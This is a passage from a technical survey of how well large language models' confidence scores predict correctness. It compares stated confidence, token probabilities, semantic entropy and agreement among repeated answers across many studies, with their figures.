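Kadavath and colleagues were optimistic after testing base models (trained only to predict text) with up to 52 billion parameters. The models answered trivia questions, did arithmetic, completed passages, solved mathematics problems and wrote short programs. The largest model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

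The good calibration depended on the prompt, though. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5 without worked examples, but fairly well calibrated with twenty. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, much as rescaling would. They also came from the same test as the questions, so this version of P(True) still needs graded answers to closely matching questions, though far fewer than a trained estimator does.

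Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped. The gain was clear on short answers and smaller on programs and worked mathematics solutions.

A year later, Tian and colleagues tested chat models, which developers train further on human judgments of their replies. They used about 2,800 questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what they call the model's conditional probability, often with half the ECE. They estimated this probability from how often the most common answer appeared among ten samples, so their result is mostly evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than agreement among samples. They didn't directly compare it with token probabilities.

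Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the same year. Most of the confidence levels that models gave in their tests fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. When the models were simply asked for a percentage, their average ECE over eight sets of questions ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, so even GPT-4's percentages were a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

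| | Models | Questions | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Base models, 0.8 to 52 billion parameters | Trivia, arithmetic, passage completion, mathematics, code | True or False, best with twenty graded examples |
| Tian and colleagues | Chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 | Short factual questions | A probability or phrase, for one or more guesses |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Llama 2 | Arithmetic, counting, dates, common sense, law, ethics | A percentage, with five styles of prompt |

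The choice of models can't explain much of the disagreement between the two 2023 papers, since both tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The questions matter more. In Tian's tests, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA but 0.350 on TruthfulQA. A model that gives high confidence scores on almost every question will look well calibrated on questions it mostly gets right. GPT-4's stated confidence was lower on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, but not by enough to match its accuracy.

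The papers also emphasized different measures. Tian's main claim was about calibration and Xiong's main criticism was about ranking, so both could be right about the same model.

### How overconfident models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models on six sets of questions. The study was preregistered, with its main analyses fixed in advance. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

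That average combines very different results on hard and easy questions. Models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but nearly all of them were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does. A model that averaged 85% confidence on every test would be underconfident on one where it got 95% right and overconfident on one where it got 60% right. The 9-point figure therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the models.

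Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which varies difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model predicts their age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. Average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

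They also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. If a model gave the same confidence for every question, its overconfidence would rise about one point for each point of difficulty. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, so its confidence barely changed with the range it was given. The slope was 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, and the other six averaged 0.150.

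These results need some care because the analysis kept only questions for which every model gave a usable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. Most of the tests were also multiple choice or true/false. LifeEval asks for a free answer, but the question states the width of the range, so its difficulty is unusually easy to see compared with that of a question about, say, an obscure historical figure.

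*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison across models. It covers 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and compares three confidence scores that need only one answer per question. The first is the average token probability over the whole response. The second is a number the model writes to state how sure it is. For the third, a separate language model reads the response and rates how doubtful its wording sounds, for example from words like "probably" or "might".

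The wording score did best, with an average ECE and AUROC roughly 10% better than the runner-up. This seems to suggest that models express doubt better in ordinary language than in numbers, but part of the advantage may come from small models often ignoring the instructions. The judge rated those responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the score was partly detecting failures to follow the format. The token score was also a weak baseline. Because the responses included brief reasoning, its average depended on how predictable the wording of that reasoning was, as well as on confidence in the chosen option.

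Tao and colleagues found that larger models usually had better scores and that switching on a model's reasoning mode cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models, but its token probabilities were poorly calibrated. For the wording score, a model's ECE was almost no help in predicting its AUROC.

The newest models in these two comparisons date from 2025. The hard–easy effect has a simple cause, so it may well persist in the more capable models of late 2026, but the 9-point gap shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

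### Where the inflated confidence comes from

Models may be imitating people. Xiong and colleagues point out that people also tend to state confidence in round, high numbers, and that models are trained on text with this habit. Imitation would explain the multiples of five, but it can't be the only cause, because later training changes calibration a lot.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. For each question, they measured confidence in the correct option and the three wrong ones. They also ran the instruction-trained versions with and without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Averaging their results over the six models gives the following ECEs.

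| Score | Base model | After instruction training | With the chat format as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The figures for written percentages look extreme because three quarters of the options are wrong, so a model that wrote 85% for every option would have an ECE of 0.60. Even so, instruction training made all three scores worse on average, and the chat format worsened them further, but by less.

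One explanation involves reward models, which learn to predict which replies people prefer and then guide a chat model's training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they are correct. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to sound sure. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen poor calibration in models trained this way. They attributed it to reward training's tendency to concentrate probability on whichever behaviour earns the most reward. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on several multiple-choice tests, which suggests that much of the miscalibration came from the scale of the probabilities.

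Tao and colleagues report the opposite effect for Qwen3, a family of open models that both teams tested. The post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions on all three scores. However, the two teams measured confidence differently. Sanz-Guerrero's team rated every option with short, simple prompts. Tao's team rated only the chosen answer, and its prompt required reasoning, a number and hedged language in a fixed format, which a base model has had little training to produce. Post-training may therefore make models better at following complicated requests for confidence while making their underlying probabilities less reliable. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

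Models also appear to give higher confidence to answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each answer option on either the model's or the user's side of the conversation, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared on the model's side, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a written percentage and 27 for a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is therefore close to the average for the word scale. Individual differences ranged from 1.5 to 46 points.

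The proposed remedy is to show the model its answer as if the user had written it. This lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the model was asked. However, with three wrong options for every right one, almost anything that lowers confidence in all the answers will lower ECE. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the remedy helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A model can favor its own answers even when nothing in the conversation identifies who wrote them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, inserted different answers into the same place in a prompt and had the model write only the probability. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. Whatever leads a model to give a wrong answer presumably also leads it to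 rate that answer highly, so this part of the bias is hard to remove by changing who seems to be speaking.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, also looked for the causes of overconfidence inside two models with 3 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each confident error, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the true one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and measured the change in how strongly the model favored high ratings over low ones. They used the cases where the true answer sharply reduced confidence to trace which components had raised it for the wrong answer.

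Most of the effect came from a small set of components in the middle and later layers. These were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which transform the activations at each token. Zhao and colleagues represented each model as a network with more than 500,000 connections between components. Removing 3,000 of these connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Within each model, mostly the same components ranked highest on all three sets of questions.

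They then adjusted the ten most important components while the model was writing its confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, this reduced one model's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and the other's from 0.570 to 0.020. The second model could have reached such figures without any ability to pick out its errors. Its Brier score after the adjustment was 0.161, and if a fifth of its answers were right, a constant confidence of 20% would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. The method also still depends on graded answers, because it uses known errors to find the direction of adjustment and the best strength differed between the models.

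Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain better information about their accuracy than they report. They tested three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one family, a linear function of the activations tracked how often the model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. Another linear function predicted the confidence the model would write. The two functions used almost unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Unrelated directions are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so the low similarity alone is modest evidence. It is more persuasive that calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven when they steered the written confidence towards the internal estimate of accuracy.

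Miao and Ungar also found that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned in the later layers when the model only rated its confidence, but opposed each other when it also solved the problem in the same reply. This need not conflict with the good calibration of reasoning models on LifeEval, because they studied small models without special training in reasoning, and asking such a model to think step by step is a much weaker intervention than that training. Tian and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step prompts did not noticeably improve the calibration of GPT-3.5's stated confidence.

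### How the protocol can reverse a comparison

Kim and Kang show that whether a stated confidence is better than a token probability can depend on the text placed before the answer when its token probabilities are computed, a detail that papers often leave out. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions, for 20 combinations. Each model first wrote an answer and a confidence under the prompt of Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then changed only the text before the answer, keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed. They averaged over tokens, so the score did not penalize long answers.

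| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC, token score | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks answers much better than token probabilities with the bare question, but the reverse is true with the original prompt. The better score changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only changes too large to be due to chance. The ECE gap between the two scores shifted by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the gap itself under the bare question, 0.304.

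The wording of an answer probably explains much of this. When the model is asked a bare question, a short answer such as "Paris" shares probability with longer wordings such as "It's Paris", and an instruction to give only a short guess removes that competition. Consistent with this, asking for a short answer produced most of the change in AUROC, and asking for a confidence rating added only a little. When the models chose among lettered options, AUROC shifted by an average of just 0.043, and which score had the higher AUROC never changed.

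For someone deciding whether to show a model's answer to a user, it makes sense to read token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, because that is how the score will be used. For these models, token probabilities also compare better with stated confidence under that prompt, so a study that reads them after a bare question may overstate the advantage of stated confidence.

Reasoning can distort the comparison in the other direction. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but their prompts asked for reasoning first. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it is almost certain to give the letter C, even if it expressed doubts earlier. The probability of the final letter then reflects consistency with the reasoning more than confidence in the answer.

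Stated confidence also varies with the form of an answer. TriviaQA lists several acceptable forms of each answer. In Kim and Kang's tests, the main form received 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. The gap between a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong answer was only 5.6 points, so an answer's form could affect stated confidence more than its correctness did.

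### What better prompts fix

The most useful change is to ask for several guesses. Considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people, and a model that has to divide probability among four candidates should be less likely to give the first one 95%. The table shows Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4. Each cell gives the ECE, then the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers kept. A larger area is better.

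| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078; 0.950 | 0.219; 0.820 | 0.445; 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024; 0.937 | 0.201; 0.843 | 0.350; 0.622 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041; 0.959 | 0.056; 0.815 | 0.198; 0.619 |

On SciQ, asking for four guesses cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.201 to 0.056. Keeping the single guess and fitting a temperature on a fifth of the questions cut it to 0.084. On TruthfulQA, four guesses gave an ECE of 0.198 and the fitted temperature gave 0.156. A better prompt can therefore achieve about as much as a simple rescaling, without any graded answers. Developers who have graded answers can go further and train a model to state calibrated confidence, which makes the model a kind of supervised estimator.

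The second number in each cell changes much less. Asking for four guesses improved it slightly on TriviaQA, worsened it on SciQ and left it almost the same on TruthfulQA. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar pattern across five prompts, which included reasoning step by step, rating each step, and judging the answer in a separate conversation. The prompts reduced ECE, but AUROC mostly stayed close to the level of random guessing. Some of the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy, while confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. No prompt was best in every case. Judging the answer in a separate conversation gave GPT-4 its most consistent gains, while GPT-3.5 did best with several guesses.

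Asking the same question several times improved the ranking more. For GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompts, agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for a single stated confidence. The gain was largest on school mathematics, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927, and smaller on professional law, from 0.522 to 0.656.

Xiong and colleagues also weighted each of GPT-4's sampled answers by its stated confidence. This beat a plain count of matching answers on five of six question sets, but on the mathematics problems AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.410. The average AUROC over the six sets was 0.669 with both methods.

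## Confidence from token probabilities and repeated answers

Software can compute a confidence score without asking the model how sure it is. It can use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens as it wrote, or measure how much the model's answers vary when the same question is asked several times.

### Scores from a single answer

Write *p*ₜ for the probability the model gave to token *t* of its answer, given the question and the tokens before it, and *T* for the number of tokens. The sequence probability is the product of all the *p*ₜ. To stop long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, people often use the geometric mean instead, which is the length-normalized probability:

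exp( (1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*ₜ ).

Perplexity is the inverse of that number,

PPL = exp( −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*ₜ ),

so low perplexity means high confidence. It is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and 4 if every token had a probability of 0.25, as in a blind choice among four tokens. An answer with 0.9 for every token has a perplexity of 1.11, whatever its length.

Papers use these names loosely. Kapoor and colleagues print the perplexity formula without its minus sign, which turns it into the length-normalized probability. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts perplexity from 1 to get an uncertainty, which makes sense only for the inverse of perplexity. In the software library that Agnimo and colleagues used, the score called perplexity is the logarithm of perplexity, and the one called maximum sequence probability is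 a negative logarithm. The different versions of each score give the same AUROC once higher values mean higher confidence in all of them, but their raw values aren't comparable between papers.

Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model didn't choose. At each position it is

*H*ₜ = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*),

where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary, and the usual score is the average over the answer. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). If fifty rivals have 0.01 each, it is 2.65. Sequence probability and perplexity treat the two cases alike.

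Length normalization also has a drawback, since it can hide a low probability on one important token. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 each and one, a name, with a probability of 0.1. The sequence probability is 0.09, but the length-normalized probability is 0.79 because the predictable tokens dilute the effect of the improbable one. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalization but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification, despite some success in experiments.

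### From multiple choice to free text

These scores suit single-letter answers better than free text, where they depend on the wording as well as on the fact.

Kapoor and colleagues compared multiple-choice with open-ended MMLU on all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B. The AUROC of the chosen letter's probability rises with model ability, but the AUROC of perplexity on free-text answers does not. At least up to 2024, better models alone therefore didn't solve the problem of getting reliable confidence estimates for open-ended answers.

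Token probabilities can still work well on free-text questions that leave little choice of wording. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, asked for a single name or term, such as the winner of a certain award in a certain period. On their questions with one right answer, Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.809, level with the best agreement scores. Kim and Kang's prompts, which asked for a short guess, also made token probabilities more useful. Token probabilities therefore seem to suffer more from freedom of wording than from the lack of answer options. Trained probes also often fail to beat sequence probability on questions unlike their training data.

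Claim-conditioned probability, which *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) includes in a benchmark of scientific questions, ignores some differences of wording and needs only one answer. The method starts with the most probable alternatives for each token. A small model picks out those that would keep the meaning and those that would contradict it, and the score leaves out the rest. Suppose the answer so far is "The capital is", and the next token is "Paris" with probability 0.6, "located" with 0.3 or "London" with 0.1. "Located" neither keeps the meaning of "Paris" nor contradicts it, so the confidence in "Paris" is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86. The answer's score is the product of these values over all its tokens.

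### Semantic entropy step by step

Most work on the wording problem uses repeated answers. The best-known score of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues tested more widely in 2024. Computing it takes four steps.

1. Sample. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1. It also answers once at a temperature of 0.1, and this is the answer to be graded.
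2. Cluster. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgment. It compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing cluster, so ten answers that share a meaning need nine comparisons. All 45 pairs come up only if every answer means something different.
3. Sum. The probability of a meaning is the total probability of the wordings in its cluster. Dividing by the total over all clusters makes the probabilities add up to 1.
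4. Take the entropy. With *P*(*c*) for the probability of meaning *c*, semantic entropy is −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*).

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, gives four answers with these probabilities.

| Answer | Probability *p* | −*p* log *p* |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The entropy over wordings is the sum of the last column, about 1.17 nats, which suggests a good deal of doubt. The first three answers form one cluster with a probability of 0.9, and "London" forms another with 0.1. The entropy over meanings is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33 nats. An even split between two cities would give 0.69.

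If token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each cluster can replace *P*(*c*). If nine out of ten answers mean Paris, the entropy is again 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well, which makes it useful for closed models that return only text.

Clustering can wrongly separate answers that agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate clusters because a year doesn't entail an exact date, and semantic entropy wrongly signalled an error. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops entailment and groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each text. Distance takes less computation, but there is no more reason to trust a distance threshold than entailment to group answers as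 a reader would.

Semantic entropy also gives every answer to a question the same score, so in the example "London" gets the same 0.33 as "Paris". Kapoor and colleagues avoid this by using the probability of the cluster closest to the answer, which would be 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London.

Two other agreement scores, Deg and EigV, are computed from a table of how similar each pair of samples is. Deg is one minus the average similarity. EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings from the table's eigenvalues. If ten answers split nine to one, with a similarity of 1 within a meaning and 0 between meanings, Deg is 0.18 and EigV is 2. If they split five to five, Deg rises to 0.5 but EigV is still 2. In practice the similarities fall between 0 and 1, so EigV isn't a whole number and the two scores usually rise and fall together.

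### How well agreement predicts correctness

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, general knowledge, life science, search queries and arithmetic word problems. The answers were about a sentence long. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Accounting for meaning therefore raised AUROC by 0.10 with the same samples and model. Semantic entropy's AUROC varied only from 0.78 to 0.81 between model families.

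Those models date from 2023 or earlier. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine newer open models that write out their reasoning, on two sets of mathematics problems and three of factual questions. They drew 100 extra answers per question and used the share that matched the original answer as the confidence in that answer.

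| Study | Agreement | Token probabilities | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, sentence-length answers | 0.790 | 0.691 (entropy over wordings) | 0.698 (P(True)) |
| Zollo and colleagues, reasoning models | 0.836 | 0.655 (length-normalized) | 0.635 (stated) |
| Wang and colleagues, one right answer | 0.802 | 0.809 (perplexity) | 0.584 (stated) |

Agreement between repeated answers has a clearly higher AUROC than token probability in the first two rows. The two tie in the third, where the answers are short and clustering has little to correct. Zollo's token score averages over the whole response, including the reasoning, so it mostly measures how predictable the reasoning is. Restricting it to the final answer lowered its AUROC to 0.622, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the answer.

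Zollo and colleagues also trained a probe. It reached 0.732, far below agreement among 100 samples, but it needed only 200 graded answers for training and one response at the time of use.

Ou and colleagues compared 16 confidence scores on answers given without reasoning. Averaged over seven measures and four small open models, Deg and EigV ranked first and sequence probability second, ahead of semantic entropy. But on trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, several scores separated right from wrong answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.70 for Deg, EigV and semantic entropy and 0.71 for perplexity. Deg and EigV had an ECE of 0.50, against 0.66 for semantic entropy, so part of their lead comes from the raw scale of the scores, which a fitted rescaling would change. The same model was almost never right on school mathematics without reasoning, so differences between scores there are mostly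 noise.

In all of these studies, repeated answers provide information about whether an answer is correct, but the findings differ on how much of that information token probabilities already contain. Developers with graded answers can train a model to combine several scores instead of choosing one.

### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement between repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They built two kinds of test set, one pairing right answers with self-consistent errors only and the other pairing them with errors that varied between samples. The figures below average their AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

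| Score | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on graded answers | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition. If every wrong answer in the test has perfect agreement, no right answer can have more, so an agreement score computed from those samples can't exceed 0.5. Token probabilities do little better than chance, since a model that always gives the same answer tends to give it a high probability. P(True) does somewhat better. The probe does best, but all the wrong answers in its training set were repeated errors, and a probe trained on an ordinary mixture would have had fewer of them to learn from.

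Larger models don't seem to make fewer repeated errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of all errors.

But different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86. Some of the gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's science answers, a probe used alone got 0.874 when trained on a 70-billion-parameter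 model's activations and 0.813 when trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's.

### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement between repeated answers can also be misleading, because a question may have several correct answers. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers two questions 20 times each and gets each right 18 times. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it answers acetaminophen 18 times, so its agreement is 0.9. Asked to name a nonprescription drug for a headache, it answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen twelve times. Acetaminophen then gets a confidence of only 0.3, although the model is just as reliable on this question.

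Their test set has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, written from the same templates to keep difficulty similar. As the number of right answers went from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its average agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Mixing all the questions lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.802 to 0.753 and that of perplexity from 0.809 to 0.738. Scores that judge one answer in a separate step fell less, but most started lower.

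Agreement fell more in the larger model, by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama compared with 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each model has learned, since a model that has learned six winners of a prize can alternate among them, while one that has learned a single winner keeps repeating that name.

Their remedy is to add up the sequence probabilities of all the sampled answers, without clustering them or dividing by the total. If a model splits its probability evenly between two names, the two sum to 1, but if it is guessing among hundreds, the sampled names account for only a small part of its probability. On the full mixture, the sum had a modestly higher AUROC than agreement (0.767 against 0.753). The method depends on short answers, because with full sentences every sequence probability would be small, even on questions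 the model could answer reliably.

### The charge that these scores only cluster

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) generalize from these failures in *Position*, whose full title describes uncertainty quantification as "just unsupervised clustering". Semantic entropy explicitly sorts answers into clusters. EigV does so implicitly, because its eigenvalue calculation is a standard way to count clusters. They argue that P(True) checks whether an answer lies in a region of the model's activations that represents high confidence. Clustering can measure how tightly points group together, but not whether a group corresponds to anything real, so they conclude that these scores measure a model's consistency but not its correctness.

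They add that the scores depend on arbitrary settings such as temperature, and that different scores flag different answers as uncertain. On one set of science questions, they took the 10% of answers that each score rated most uncertain. To compare two scores, they divided the number of answers in both groups by the number in at least one. This overlap was 0.080 for semantic entropy and P(True), only slightly above the roughly 0.053 expected from two random tenths. It was only 0.134 for semantic entropy and EigV, even though both use the same kind of evidence.

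The description fits semantic entropy and EigV well but fits P(True) badly. The evidence offered that it fits P(True) is a plot in which answers with high and low scores occupy separate regions of the model's activations. But the model computes P(True) from its activations, so some separation is bound to appear. Chen and colleagues say the argument doesn't apply to perplexity, token entropy, disagreement among separately trained models, or estimators trained on graded answers. They recommend the trained estimators.

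Even where the description fits, it doesn't follow that semantic entropy is blind to the truth. Its calculation doesn't refer to the truth, but an AUROC of 0.79 or 0.84 means that agreement and correctness often go together. Most questions have many wrong answers and few right ones, so independent guesses tend to differ. Chen and colleagues anticipate this argument and respond that easy cases dominate the average, and that agreement fails exactly where an error is most dangerous.

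The figures from Tan and colleagues allow a rough test of that answer. If a fraction *f* of a model's errors are repeated ones, the overall AUROC of semantic entropy is a weighted average of the two columns in their table:

AUROC ≈ 0.46*f* + 0.88(1 − *f*).

The formula gives 0.80 when a fifth of errors are repeated, close to what Farquhar and Zollo found, and 0.67 when half are. A good average can therefore hide a group of errors on which the score is useless, as Chen and colleagues say. The formula also suggests that agreement should become less useful as models improve and the repeated errors remain. Data from Zollo and colleagues weakly support this. Among five Qwen3 models, the AUROC of agreement was highest for the smallest, at 0.852, and between 0.808 and 0.828 for the rest. It also varied by question set, from 0.903 on multilingual mathematics to 0.718 on WebQuestions, which includes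 questions with several right answers.

The complaint that agreement depends on sampling settings has less support. Agreement becomes meaningless as temperature approaches zero, but Farquhar and colleagues found little sensitivity to sampling details. Zollo and colleagues trained a predictor of agreement and found no important difference between temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

Chen and colleagues propose judging scores by the share of errors caught when at most one right answer in a thousand triggers a false alarm. This seems a poor test for the repeated errors that concern them. An alarm that strict flags only the most scattered answers, so a score could do well on the test and miss every repeated error. Testing repeated errors separately, as Tan and colleagues did, is more direct. Withholding answers below a higher score threshold won't filter out repeated errors either, because they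 have the highest agreement of all.

### Getting the benefit of agreement from one answer

The other obstacle is the computation that repeated sampling requires. In Zollo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 models generated between 530 and 1,740 tokens on average to answer a factual question, most of them reasoning. Sampling ten extra answers multiplies the computation for a reply by eleven. Comparing the answers adds almost nothing, since one entailment check took between 0.06% and 3% of the computation needed to write a response. For reasoning models, then, it hardly matters that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, but the computation needed for sampling is a bigger problem than it was for one-line answers.

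Zollo and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each answer by sampling in advance, on questions without answer keys. If a model's first response is an answer it gives 70% of the time, a second response will match it with probability 0.7. One pair of responses gives only a rough estimate of this probability for a single question, but across many questions whose answers have similar token probabilities, the share of matching pairs estimates the average agreement. Isotonic regression then converts each token probability into an expected match rate. At the time of use, the model answers once and the software looks up the match rate for that answer's token probability.

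This reduced the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 without any graded answers, though AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647. To improve the ranking, the team trained a small probe on the model's activations to predict whether another response would match. With five responses per training question, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.708. Its improvement over token probabilities was about two thirds that of a similar probe trained on real grades. Zollo and colleagues prove that the final rescaling becomes calibrated to agreement as the number of questions grows. They note that this doesn't guarantee calibration to correctness, and a probe trained on agreement will assign high confidence to errors the model repeats.

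### Borrowing the base model's probabilities

Chat models are usually more overconfident than the base models they were trained from. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the chat model to write the answer and the base model to estimate confidence in it. In the simpler of its two methods, the confidence score is the average probability that the base model assigns to the tokens of the chat model's answer, given the question.

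That requires running a second model of the same size. The other method avoids this by training a linear map from the chat model's final activations to those of the base model, using questions and the chat model's answers but no grades. After training, the software applies the map and runs only the base model's last layer, which turns the mapped activations into token probabilities without changing the chat model's answers.

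Tan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of free-text questions and on multiple-choice MMLU. The figures below are averages over all 15 combinations of model and question set.

| Score | Graded answers needed | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model's token probabilities | No | 0.370 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | No | 0.357 |
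| Stated confidence | No | 0.287 |
| Linear map to the base model | No | 0.186 |
| Base model reads the answer | No | 0.164 |
| Chat model's token probabilities with a fitted temperature | Yes | 0.087 |

Using the base model cuts the calibration error by more than half, but a single temperature fitted on graded answers roughly halves it again. That advantage depends on fitting the temperature to similar questions. When it was fitted on a different set, its ECE was worse by 0.089 on average, while the linear map did about as well as before. BaseCal is therefore most useful when there are no graded answers or the questions are expected to change.

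It is less clear that the base model ranks answers better. The paper reports no AUROC, but its Brier scores give some indication. On trivia questions with Llama, the Brier score was 0.172 for the base model and 0.170 for the chat model with a fitted temperature, at similar ECE. Since the temperature hardly affects ranking, the base model probably separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the unadjusted chat model. The paper also shows that answers above a given confidence threshold are more often right under BaseCal, but that could happen without better ranking, because lower confidence scores leave fewer answers above the threshold.

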